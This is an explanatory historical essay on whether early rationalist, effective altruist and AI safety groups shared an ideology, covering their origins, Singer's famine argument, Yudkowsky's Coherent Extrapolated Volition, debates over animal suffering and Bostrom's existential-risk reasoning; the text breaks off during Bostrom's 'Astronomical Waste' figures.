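# Did the early rationalist, effective altruist and AI safety groups share one ideology?

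## Who were the three groups, and how did they begin?

The rationalists, the effective altruists and the first people to work on AI safety were three overlapping groups that formed between about 2000 and 2016. They formed largely on blogs and mailing lists, and met mainly in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. The rationalists gathered around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and tried to reason better and correct their own biases. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and act on the answer, often through donations or their choice of career. AI safety here means work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. People called the early work Friendly AI.

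Outsiders and some members often describe the three groups as one movement with one aim, to reduce suffering and existential risk. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. How well this description of the groups fits depends a good deal on who their members were and how they met.

### From a mailing list to LessWrong

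The oldest strand began in the late 1990s on a mailing list called "extropians". Most of its subscribers were transhumanists, people who hope to overcome the biological limits of human life through technology. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know. Yudkowsky, then twenty, started a separate list for the most shocking ideas and named it SL4, for "Shock Level Four". Its first email went out on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. An early subscriber recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the list discussed all kinds of wild ideas, but that the biggest was artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities) and whether it would be dangerous by default.

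On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The "singularity" is a hypothetical point at which smarter-than-human machines change the world in ways no one can predict. According to MIRI's own history, the founders first aimed to speed up progress towards such machines, and turned to making them safe over the next three years.

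The rationalist community grew out of Yudkowsky's difficulties with this project. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, the people on SL4 frustrated him, and he tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. He then went quiet to work on AI directly, but made less progress than he wanted. He decided instead to teach the reasoning skills he thought AI safety research needed, until a culture existed that could find and train researchers without him. He already had this idea years earlier, in April 2003, when he told the SL4 list that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality.

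The blog used for the teaching, Overcoming Bias, came from Oxford. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, had founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the university in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's prospects. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute started Overcoming Bias as a group blog in November 2006. Its principal writers were Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI research associate. In February 2009 Yudkowsky seeded LessWrong, a community site, with his own posts from the blog, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

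LessWrong's users came to refine what the site called the art of human rationality, and many of them had no plan to work on AI. The Singularity Institute also found staff there. In a list of its 2009 accomplishments, which Timelines quotes, the Institute described the site as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and added that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the organisation there.

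### How small AI safety was

In the 2000s only a handful of people worked on AI safety. Some were at the Singularity Institute and others at FHI, where researchers worried about AI and discussed it but had not yet made it a core part of their academic research. Sandberg puts FHI's early research staff at three salaried people besides Bostrom, and for the first few years they spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement. AI was one of several topics at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke. FHI's focus changed after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and found the chapter on AI growing too large. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

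Most of the people who took AI safety seriously in those years also read or wrote for the rationalist blogs, and one man had founded both the Singularity Institute and LessWrong. Comparing the rationalists with the AI safety people before about 2012 therefore mostly means comparing a readership with some of its own members. The main exception was FHI, where Bostrom and his colleagues held university posts, wrote for academic journals, and had reached the subject through a wider interest in what might end or transform human civilisation. Even they, however, had launched the blog from which LessWrong grew. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* characterises the period from 2000 to 2012 by its close connections with transhumanism, a background that the effective altruists generally did not share.

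### Charity evaluators, utilitarians and Oxford philosophers

Effective altruism had several starting points, and people at some of them had never heard of the others. In the United States, a few colleagues in finance formed an informal group to find the best charities to give to, and discovered that good data often did not exist. Two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, set up GiveWell in 2007 to do the research full time, with money from the rest of the group. According to *History of effective altruism*, an article on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, GiveWell funded only work in global health and development until 2014. Effective altruists call a field like this a cause area, meaning a broad problem to which people give money or work, such as global poverty, farmed animals or the risk from AI.

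A second group formed around moral theory. Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong according to their outcomes. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that counts everyone's well-being equally and adds it up, so a stranger on another continent matters as much as a neighbour. In late 2006 Seth Baum turned a personal blog called Felicifia into a group blog for utilitarians, and in 2008 Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper created a public forum with the same name. Contributors to Felicifia discussed the welfare of wild animals, whether to give now or later, and "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The EA Forum lists Toby Ord, Carl Shulman and Brian Tomasik among the contributors.

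Jacy Reese Anthis found the Felicifia forum as a schoolboy in rural Texas. In *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, Anthis (2022) recalls asking there in January 2010 which careers a utilitarian should consider. Users suggested earning money to give away, working directly on a problem, and building a movement. Effective altruists still divide careers in much the same way. The forum's users also knew about the Singularity Institute. In *Felicifia a utilitarianism forum*, a LessWrong user pointed out a Felicifia thread about whether the Institute was the best charity.

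The Oxford group began with an argument about poverty. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that if we have a duty to save a child drowning in a pond, even if it ruins a good suit, we have the same duty to save distant children by giving up luxuries. When Toby Ord, another philosopher, defended such ideas as an undergraduate, people would ask why he didn't give all his money to the starving. He eventually decided that the suggestion was sensible and worked out what his donations could achieve. The Fred Hollows Foundation could cure a person of blindness for about £24. If Ord earned a professor's salary and kept living like a student, his lifetime donations, roughly £1 million, could cure around 42,000 people.

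Ord, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 for people willing to do something similar. Members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income, for the rest of their lives, to the organisations they believe are most cost-effective. Thirty people joined that month. Within a year there were 64, and they had pledged $21 million, or about $330,000 each. Kaufman (2023) points out in *When Did EA Start?* that the group then focused only on global poverty. Ord himself had wider interests, and already had a post at Bostrom's institute, which studied human extinction. LessWrong's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists him as a research associate there, alongside Hanson.

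In February 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started a careers project called High Impact Careers, which launched publicly that November as 80,000 Hours. The name refers to the approximate number of hours in a working life. The project's advice was not tied to charity, and it moved the focus in Oxford to what MacAskill called "ethical life-optimisation more generally".

### Choosing the name

By the summer of 2011, the people running Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours wanted to hire staff, which required a single legal charity over both organisations. They also had no good name for themselves. *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (MacAskill, 2014) reprints an email from that October in which the writer called "do-gooder", the current term in "the utilitarianesque community", terrible. The fuller, half-joking version was "super-hardcore do-gooder".

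They went about it methodically. An organiser sorted everyone's suggestions into three lists. One held words for the kind of person, among them altruist, philanthropist, utilitarian and consequentialist. Another held words for the manner, such as hardcore, rational, evidence-based and effective, and the last held words for the body itself, such as alliance, institute or centre. Out of these came a shortlist of fifteen names, including Rational Altruist Community, Effective Utilitarian Community, High Impact Alliance and Centre for Effective Altruism. Seventeen people voted in early December 2011, and Centre for Effective Altruism won clearly. (MacAskill's post dates the vote to 5 December; MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, has the 3rd.)

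The voters chose "altruism", a word that commits nobody to a moral theory, over a utilitarian name, and MacAskill later argued that people with many different moral views should be able to take up effective altruism. But the choice is weak evidence of what the voters believed, because by his account nobody felt strongly about it at the time. They expected the Centre to be a legal shell with no public presence, and MacAskill thought the phrase too abstract to catch on. 80,000 Hours nevertheless began using it, and someone set up a Facebook group under the name in November 2012. In February 2013 Kaufman reported that the community seemed to have settled on it, in an update to *A Name for a Movement?* (2012), his post listing the competing terms. GiveWell had used "rational altruism" for a while before switching.

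The term was older than the vote and first appeared among the futurists. In January 2003, a contributor named Anand wrote an entry called "EffectiveAltruism" on the SL4 wiki. Anand argued that a person with $1,000 to give could do more lasting good than by supporting an AIDS charity, and that the best way known was work towards the singularity. Yudkowsky used "effective altruist" once on Overcoming Bias in 2007. When commenters on MacAskill's post suggested that Oxford had taken the term from him, Yudkowsky declined most of the credit, replying that there are only so many things to call the idea and that people reinvent phrases by accident. He seems to have been right. The 2003 entry is more interesting for its reasoning than for its title, because it shows that someone in the AI strand was comparing uses of a charitable dollar four years before GiveWell opened, and had reached a conclusion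 that GiveWell's founders did not share.

### One movement out of four communities

Kaufman's judgement is that there was no effective altruism movement at the start of 2008 and that there was one by 2012. Anthis describes those years as the convergence of at least four communities:

- the Singularity Institute and LessWrong;
- GiveWell, together with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna;
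- Felicifia;
- Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, in Oxford.

Anthis also includes many people who belonged to none of the four, such as readers of Singer and development economists who tested aid programmes with randomised trials. On this account, dozens of people were working on effective altruism full time, under one name or another, before 2012, so no small set of founders created it.

Ryan Carey, who had helped to create the Felicifia forum, accepted the list of four but disagreed about how much each had contributed. Carey wrote that for effective altruism's first decade, most of its key institutions came from Oxford, and after that from GiveWell, which acted more as a grantmaker than as a community hub. The rationalists supplied many important ideas and introduced important people, but their organisations mostly served their own community. Carey ranked Felicifia third or fourth, describing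 it as a loose social network that helped people meet, while most of the work happened elsewhere.

Carey's correction is easier to believe because he was playing down a forum he had helped to build. Anthis agreed that Oxford had mattered more than Felicifia and held only that the origins were broader than most people think. The two accounts are compatible, since the ideas and early members came from all four communities, while the organisations that carried the effective altruism name were built mainly by the Oxford community. Both men also guessed that something like effective altruism would have appeared even without Ord and MacAskill, because so many people were already moving towards it.

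This history complicates any comparison of the three groups. The rationalists and the Singularity Institute were one of the sources of effective altruism, so some resemblance between them existed from the beginning, and finding it does not reveal a hidden unity. The older organisations also did not start out as parts of the movement. In Kaufman's view, the Singularity Institute was not at first recognisable as effective altruism and had no community attached to it, though both of these things changed later.

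### Four ways of being one movement

"They shared an ideology" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Sharing an ideology can mean having the same ultimate values, that is, wanting the same things for their own sake. Two people with different ultimate values might both give to the Singularity Institute. One may be a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, whoever has it. The other may want humanity to survive and flourish without believing that well-being can be added up.

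Sharing an ideology can also mean that the groups had the same priorities and put their money and working hours into the same causes. People with identical values can still have different priorities. Two utilitarians on Felicifia, for example, could agree about everything that ultimately matters but disagree about whether to fund malaria nets or AI research.

Those two may differ in how they judge what works. GiveWell's founders looked for data on what charities had achieved. No such data can exist for the prevention of human extinction, so anyone comparing the two has to decide how far to trust an argument about probabilities. That is a question of method, and the three groups could have answered it differently even if their values and priorities matched.

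The last possibility is that the groups shared people and institutions, including forums, offices and staff. This is the easiest of the four to document, but also the easiest to read too much into. Toby Ord belonged to both Giving What We Can and the Future of Humanity Institute when the first dealt only with poverty and the second studied extinction. His membership connects the two organisations, but it doesn't show whether the people who signed Giving What We Can's pledge cared about the same things as Bostrom.

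## Did all three set out to reduce suffering?

Of the three groups, the effective altruists have the strongest claim to have set out to reduce suffering, since one of the texts that most influenced them was about a famine. The Singularity Institute began with a different purpose and then changed it. The rationalists taught a skill and let readers decide what to use it for.

### Singer's argument about famine

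In November 1971 poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had so far given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, while its share of the cost of developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, had already passed £275 million. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries could not justify responding like this. His reasoning runs as follows:

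1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. By giving to famine relief we can prevent such suffering and death, and much of what we would give up, such as new clothes we don't need for warmth, matters far less.
4. So we ought to give the money, and it is wrong not to.

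Singer didn't defend the first premise, and told readers who rejected it to stop there. His conclusion depends mostly on the second, under which neither the distance of the victims nor the number of other people who could help affects what a person ought to do. Singer rejected the argument that nobody owes more than £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone in a similar position gave that much. He pointed out that most people won't give £5, so a person who gives more will prevent more suffering.

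The second premise seems to require giving until a further gift would cause the giver as much suffering as it relieved, and Singer accepted this. He also offered a weaker version, under which we ought to prevent something very bad when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. This version still obliges a passer-by to save the child in the pond, because muddy clothes are not morally significant. The philosopher John Arthur objected that people can disagree about what is significant, and that someone could consider dressing fashionably significant without being obviously irrational. Singer agreed in a later postscript that this made the duty too easy to avoid, and he stood by the stronger version.

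Singer's argument is mostly for reducing suffering, though it also treats death as bad and lets readers count other things as bad too. It doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Singer leaned towards that view, but wrote in the postscript that he had wanted to persuade anyone who accepted the premises. He also quoted Thomas Aquinas, who held that people owe their surplus to the poor.

### What the first effective altruists wanted

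On its page *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, Giving What We Can credits Singer's essay with "inspiring the modern effective giving movement". Its early work stayed close to his subject. According to *Lessons of Effective Altruism*, a review of books by MacAskill and Singer, the group grew out of MacAskill and Ord's research on the cost-effectiveness of charities fighting global poverty. While it dealt with poverty alone, its members were in practice paying to prevent disease, blindness and early death among the world's poorest people, so "reducing suffering" is a fair summary of what they did.

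It is less reliable as a summary of what they valued. An organisation can restrict itself to poverty because the evidence there is good, or because a narrow pledge is easier to explain, while its founders care about much else. The same review describes effective altruism's focus as "improving individual welfare", which is broader than reducing suffering, since a person who was never in pain can still become better off. When the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote in 2015 that the movement had begun as "mostly about fighting global poverty" and was drifting towards AI, several effective altruists replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that it had always been about challenging received wisdom and using evidence. That defines the movement by its method and leaves open which causes it should support.

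Felicifia's users were much more definite about values: they were utilitarians, who counted happiness as well as suffering. Anthis reached this view in 2004, aged twelve, before he knew it had a name. In an English essay he compared ethics to a tree whose trunk was the "greatest happiness rule", by which the best action is the one that spreads the most happiness. Buddhist ideas about reducing suffering also interested him, and he once asked on Felicifia whether teaching people Buddhism might do more good than teaching them utilitarianism. He now calls this silly and is glad it did not catch on. The utilitarianism they started from gives suffering no priority over happiness, though some utilitarians did come to give it priority.

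Felicifia was not typical of the later movement either. Anthis recalls that many people who joined between 2008 and 2012 were "die-hard utilitarians", but says this was true of a far smaller fraction of newcomers by 2022.

### From building AI to making it safe

In 2004 Yudkowsky explained the thinking behind the Singularity Institute's first aim, to make superhuman AI arrive sooner. He wrote that at sixteen he had made a huge philosophical blunder about how morality works. He had concluded that to create a friendly AI he only had to build a powerful, self-improving one and "wave it cheerily on its way". He seems to have assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it. If that were true, anyone who wanted less suffering, or more of any other good, should have helped to build the machine as fast as possible.

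This account comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), where he adds that the problem was so uncomfortable that he did not admit it existed until he was twenty. He co-founded the Institute at that age, so he may have seen the difficulty early and taken longer to rebuild the Institute's plans around it. He was working on the problem by the next year. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the design features that a benevolent AI would need, and treated whether such a mind would benefit the world as a separate question from how to create it.

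By 2004 Yudkowsky thought that an AI built without this care would probably kill everyone, even without malice. For example, an AI trained to make humans smile might end up with a goal that it could best satisfy by filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He worried most about well-intentioned university and corporate researchers, because he thought they were far more likely than terrorists to build such an AI first.

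One heading in his list of motives was "Defend humans, the future of humankind, and humane nature". By "humane" he meant the qualities people wish they had, rather than all the qualities they do have. He valued the six billion people then alive, the trillions or more who might live later, and what he called the light in the heart of humanity. He listed love, fairness, compassion, sexuality, moral argument and juvenile mischief as parts of this light. Happiness is one of more than fifteen items on the list, which does not include freedom from pain.

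Yudkowsky also thought that someone could solve the technical problems and still fail by giving the AI too simple a goal, such as only preventing suffering. His example was "With Folded Hands", a science fiction story in which robots protect human life and prevent pain and distress, but care nothing for other things that people love, such as liberty. He wrote of this outcome, "The future of humankind is lost".

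### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

For Yudkowsky, deciding what an AI should aim at instead was one of three problems. The others were keeping an AI's goal stable while it rewrote its own code, and finding a framework for the goal that would not lead it to wipe out humanity. He thought finding the framework was the hardest. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, was his proposal for choosing "something nice to do with the AI".

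Yudkowsky introduced the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew the facts. Someone who knew where the diamond was and gave him box A would not be helping him.

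An AI running CEV would apply the same idea to everybody. It would build a model of each person's mind and predict what that person would want under four changes:

- *If they knew more.* Fred would ask for box B.
- *If they thought faster.* Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see a much simpler way and prefer it.
- *If they were more the people they wished they were.* Suppose that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The AI would discount the wish to kill.
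- *If they had grown up farther together.* The AI would model people talking to and influencing one another, since nobody forms their values alone.

The AI would then look for coherence, meaning strong agreement among these predicted wishes with no strong disagreement to offset it. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. The AI would also need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

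The procedure was only a starting point. The AI would work out what humanity, extrapolated in this way, wanted in place of CEV, which might be a different AI, a constitution or no AI. Only two days after drafting the rules on coherence, Yudkowsky decided that most of them did not belong in this first stage. He left them in the paper but noted that he had changed his mind.

He had two reasons for being so indirect. First, he expected later generations to be horrified by some of what we accept, just as we are horrified by some of what people accepted in 1800. Programmers who wrote their own morality into an AI might make their moral errors permanent. Second, any short list of principles leaves things out. In his example, human motives have 245 components, and programmers copy rough versions of the first ten into an AI. Even if the copying works, the AI will completely disregard the other 235.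 It might, for instance, keep everyone from harm even if that meant taking away their liberty.

CEV does not guarantee less suffering. Yudkowsky imagined that only 20% of humanity might care about being nice, and that the other 80% could then vote to let people do whatever they liked with their own computers, including creating and torturing innocent minds. He called this "a real possibility" but still declined to forbid it in the design, because a programmer who fixes even one moral rule in advance has taken that decision away from humanity. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off, but could not change what it did. If preventing suffering had been his highest priority, he would surely have forbidden such torture in the design.

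Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, welcomed the removal of undefined terms such as "good" from the Institute's earlier guidelines, but complained in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that Yudkowsky still discounted politics before the singularity. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal: it would be enormously difficult to build, and human values may not converge. It also notes that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. Although nobody built an AI on this plan, the proposal is still good evidence of what he thought an AI should be for.

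Yudkowsky did not want his supporters to spend much time on such questions. As an experiment, he barred people on the SL4 mailing list from arguing about what CEV would produce unless they had donated to the Institute. A $10 donation bought 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 bought unlimited argument until the singularity. He feared that people would enjoy debating ideal worlds so much that the debates would displace the technical work. He also thought these debates mattered less than that work, because a designer's intentions make no difference to the outcome until someone can build an AI that follows them. People with quite different ultimate values could therefore support the Institute, as long as they all wanted some human future.

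### Why happiness was not enough

Yudkowsky brought the same view of value to the rationalist blogs. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, posted in November 2007, he described meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery and that the real thing could not compete. Yudkowsky replied that he would make sure never to take them, which surprised Stock.

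If happiness were the only thing worth wanting, refusing the pill would be a mistake. Yudkowsky agreed that happiness is involved in most of what we choose, but thought this proved little. He might take ibuprofen for a headache while writing a post and be glad to have less pain, but that need not be his only reason, or even his main one. Reducing all value to happiness requires showing that nothing else about the outcome ever counts, which he thought would be hard to do.

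He still thought experience mattered, and saw no value in a screensaver making beautiful pictures in a locked room where nobody would ever see them. For a discovery to have value, there had to be something true to find and a person who took joy in finding it. He also cared whether people had become happy through their own efforts or through someone's manipulation, even if they would never know the difference. He concluded that he had many ultimate values, including art, love, freedom and friendship, and that none of them could be reduced to another.

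The argument about happiness applies equally to suffering. A person who wants only to remove pain has no reason to prefer a life of real discoveries to a painless life on the pill.

In *Value is Fragile*, posted on 29 January 2009, Yudkowsky went further and argued that an AI with almost all human values might still produce a worthless future. For example, an AI that shared every human value but never got bored could find the best experience available and replay it forever. One that didn't care whether feelings were about something real could fill the future with the sensation of having helped a friend, even though no friend existed. He concluded that any future not shaped by goals with "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth.

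Readers did not have to share even the founder's best-known position on ultimate values. Hanson commented that he had considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with this conclusion. One LessWrong user later wrote that they valued only happiness, though not their own in particular.

### Rationality for any goal

The rationalist blogs taught people to form accurate beliefs and to choose actions that would achieve their goals. These skills don't determine which goals to have. Someone who has learned to revise probabilities correctly can use that skill to run a malaria charity, get rich or win at poker. *LessWrong*, a wiki article about the site, says that many members share Yudkowsky's interests in transhumanism, AI, the singularity and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), but doesn't mention a commitment to helping others.

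The case for worrying about AI depends on this separation between reasoning and goals. If good reasoning led by itself to good aims, a superintelligent machine would be safe, as Yudkowsky believed at sixteen. He came to fear AI because he decided that a mind could be superb at working out how to make smiley faces and never see a reason to stop. Since he accepted this about machines, he could hardly promise that training people to reason well would make them altruists.

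He called himself an altruist, and he had started teaching rationality partly to find people who would work on AI. But others did not necessarily join the community for the same reasons. When LessWrong users discussed an article on vegetarianism by Rob Bensinger, another member, one of them complained that it assumed every LessWrong user valued the well-being of every sentient creature. The commenter, in *Rob Bensinger on Less Wrong and vegetarianism*, was "pretty much OK with animal suffering", and said there were plenty of selfish reasons to be nice to humans but hardly any to be nice to animals. The comment shows that an ordinary member could say this on the site without pretending to care more widely, though a single comment cannot show how common the attitude was.

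### Whose suffering counted?

Singer published *Animal Liberation* three years after his article on famine, and the famine argument covers animals too if we add only the premise that their suffering is also bad. A vegan advocate tried to supply that premise on LessWrong. The advocate's earlier post, about handing out leaflets as a cheap way to reduce suffering, had drawn more than 530 comments, and many readers wanted to know why animals deserved concern at all. *Why Eat Less Meat?* answered that animals can suffer, that they do suffer a great deal, and that we can prevent it. The essay was meant for people who already cared about suffering, so someone like the commenter above, who didn't mind whether animals suffered, could accept all three claims and go on eating meat.

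Yudkowsky objected to the first step. *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness* reports that he thinks chickens are not sentient, and that he criticised people who worry about chickens but not about GPT-3, a 2020 language model that he also thinks is not sentient. According to *Eliezer Yudkowsky Thinks Chickens (and Babies) Aren't Conscious and I Know Why*, he said in 2015 that learning of sentience in cows would shock him less than learning of it in newborn babies. He argued again in 2023 that newborns are not conscious.

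These remarks make more sense if conscious experience requires a sophisticated kind of mind. In a comment under *Why I think all the species of significantly debated*, a defender of Yudkowsky suggested that he looks for evidence such as a robust model of oneself or an understanding that others have minds. An animal does not meet this standard by pulling away from a hot surface, and a newborn baby does not meet it either. On this view, a chicken may not consciously feel pain.

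The critic this commenter was answering had accused Yudkowsky of reaching his conclusion without reviewing any evidence. The blogger who collected the remarks about babies spent a day trying to understand the position and decided that it was coherent but not plausible. Scientific opinion has been moving the other way. Birch (2025) writes in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* that scientists find the idea of consciousness in all vertebrates and many invertebrates less controversial than they once did, and points to a declaration on animal consciousness that researchers issued in New York in 2024. This makes it hard to defend confidence that chickens feel nothing, though it doesn't prove that they feel pain, since there is no agreed theory of consciousness to test them against. Even a small chance of suffering matters when farmers raise chickens by the billion.

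Yudkowsky doubts that chickens suffer, which is a disagreement about facts. If he became convinced that they do, his stated values would allow him to care about it. The LessWrong user who was content with animal suffering disagreed about morality, so evidence about chickens would not resolve that disagreement.

CEV also put humans first. Yudkowsky proposed to extrapolate the wishes of the people alive at the time, and to let those wishes determine whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees later. Animals would therefore benefit if people, on reflection, wanted them to. Yudkowsky did allow that keeping chimpanzees in cages might be one of the ordinary practices that would appal us if we knew more. A utilitarian on Felicifia would have counted a chimpanzee's suffering from the start, whatever people wanted.

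Not everyone who worked on AI safety shared Yudkowsky's view of animals. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI before moving to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, spent much of his time there studying which beings deserve moral concern. His *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* opens with the aspiration "to extend empathy to every being that warrants moral concern, including animals". He considered the moral status of animals an open question that deserved careful research.

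### The menu at EA Global

Effective altruists had a more public quarrel about animals in the summer of 2015. EA Global, their main conference, met at a Google campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August, according to Matthews's report for Vox, which NextBillion republished. The organisers had to feed roughly 600 people. They first told the animal advocates that all the food would be vegan, then said a few days before the event that there would be some animal products, including meat. At the event, the main food lines offered mostly vegan dishes and no meat, and people who wanted meat could get it from a separate area.

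Animals already had an established place in the movement. Animal Charity Evaluators, which looks for the most effective animal charities, began as part of 80,000 Hours and became independent in 2013. It held a session on animal advocacy at the conference on 1 August, and later that month it urged other advocates to attend the movement's events and recruit newcomers to the cause (Animal Charity Evaluators 2015). Anthis, who gave a short presentation, recalls that he "fought very hard and ruffled a lot of feathers" to add animals to the agenda and remove meat from the menu.

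The best-known argument against serving meat came from Kelsey, a blogger at The Unit of Caring, whom Kaufman quotes in *Meat at EA Global* (2015). Kelsey argued that people who disagree deeply should respect one another's principles, and that a community should not let whoever gets angriest win. Kelsey also argued that attendees could eat what they liked elsewhere, but the conference should not endorse or pay for something that some of them thought seriously wrong.

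Kaufman accepted most of this but still thought the organisers had got it about right. He asked readers to imagine effective altruists meeting in 1915, when some are campaigning to ban alcohol and others think drinking makes life better. The organisers could serve alcohol as usual, serve it only in a separate area, let people bring their own, or forbid it. Kaufman preferred the separate area because it let the organisers make the campaigners' preference the default without announcing that the movement had settled the question. He noted that he did not drink and sympathised with the temperance side, so he was not just defending his own habits.

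Another attendee, writing in *Food Choices at EA Global* (2015), at first agreed with the arrangement, then had second thoughts. The writer suggested that many meat-eaters were resisting a vegan menu because it would imply that they had been doing something wrong for the rest of the week, and that effective altruists were supposed to be good at admitting unpleasant things about themselves. But some people needed animal products for medical reasons, and the writer had found the conference food too hard to digest. The writer proposed an experiment in which caterers would hand out coded portions of real meat and the best imitation at random, and diners would later record how much they had enjoyed theirs and whether they thought it was real.

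Nobody has established why the menu changed. In *Elon Got Me Banned From Effective Altruism. Now I'm Back* (2025), an animal rights activist wrote ten years later that insiders had blamed a request from Elon Musk, who was speaking at the conference, but this is hearsay. The activist had proposed a public protest. Others in a Facebook group called the idea "disastrously bad" because of Musk's "enormous value" to the movement, and the organisers then refused the activist entry. By 2025 the activist was attending again and found that the London and New York conferences were entirely vegan, with hardly any debate about it.

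The menu is weak evidence of what effective altruists believed, since a late change of caterer or a speaker's tastes could explain it. The arguments around it are more informative. Kelsey and Kaufman debated how a mixed group should treat a minority's moral convictions, and took for granted that the group had no shared view of animals that could settle the question. Everyone at the conference could have endorsed the slogan "reducing suffering" while disagreeing about whether most of the suffering on Earth mattered morally.

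### How well the description fits

The robots of "With Folded Hands" offer a test of how much each group's aims concerned suffering, if we imagine that they had ended all pain and distress at the cost of everyone's liberty. Singer noted that his principle does not apply when there is nothing bad left to prevent, so people would have no further duty under it unless the loss of liberty counted as bad in itself. The utilitarians of Felicifia would ask whether people could be happier still. Yudkowsky thought that such a future was lost. As a site for improving one's reasoning, LessWrong had no position on the matter.

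"Reducing suffering" therefore describes Giving What We Can's early work well, and about half of what a utilitarian on Felicifia wanted. It describes the Singularity Institute poorly, because after its change of direction the Institute was trying to preserve the possibility of a future with everything that humans value, and less pain was at most one part of that. Some rationalists cared a great deal about suffering, but reducing it was never a goal they all had to share.

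## Does reducing suffering lead to the same goal as preventing extinction?

Reducing suffering and reducing existential risk can conflict. If humanity died out painlessly tomorrow, no human would suffer again, so someone who wanted only to reduce suffering would need a further reason to prevent extinction. Some members of the three groups gave such reasons, while others concluded that human survival could lead to far more suffering than the world has ever contained.

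### Bostrom's case for survival

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly. The theft of a car affects one person, who can recover from it, while a genocide can destroy a whole people. Existential risks affect all of humanity and leave no chance of recovery, and he sorted them into four classes:

- *Bangs:* intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly, for instance in a nuclear war or because someone gives a superintelligent machine the wrong goal.
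- *Crunches:* people survive but never develop into "posthumans", beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives.
- *Shrieks:* posthumans do arise, but their world realises only a sliver of what was possible, perhaps because one selfish mind controls it.
- *Whimpers:* a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value.

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the overall probability of an existential disaster below 25%. He proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without such a disaster.

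Suffering has only a small part in Bostrom's scheme. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would count as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover, although he called such an event extremely horrible. A painless extinction would count as existential. He remarked that existential risks do not currently make any living creature suffer, and that people therefore get less of a warm glow from working on them. He also said that the idea of a bang assumes being alive is no worse than not existing. He conceded that if it were worse, humanity could choose to stop reproducing without this being an existential disaster.

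The following year he explained why survival should come before almost everything else. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity loses by putting off the settlement of space:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. With very advanced technology, the resources of each star could support about 10⁴² computer operations per second, which makes 10⁵⁵ in all.
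3. Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so 10³⁸ minds could run at once.
4. If each of them lives for a century, then a century's delay costs about 10³⁸ lives. There are roughly three billion seconds in a century, so the loss is around 10²⁹ lives per second.

Bostrom also gave a figure for biological humans, for readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person. If 10¹⁰ people lived around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would still mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

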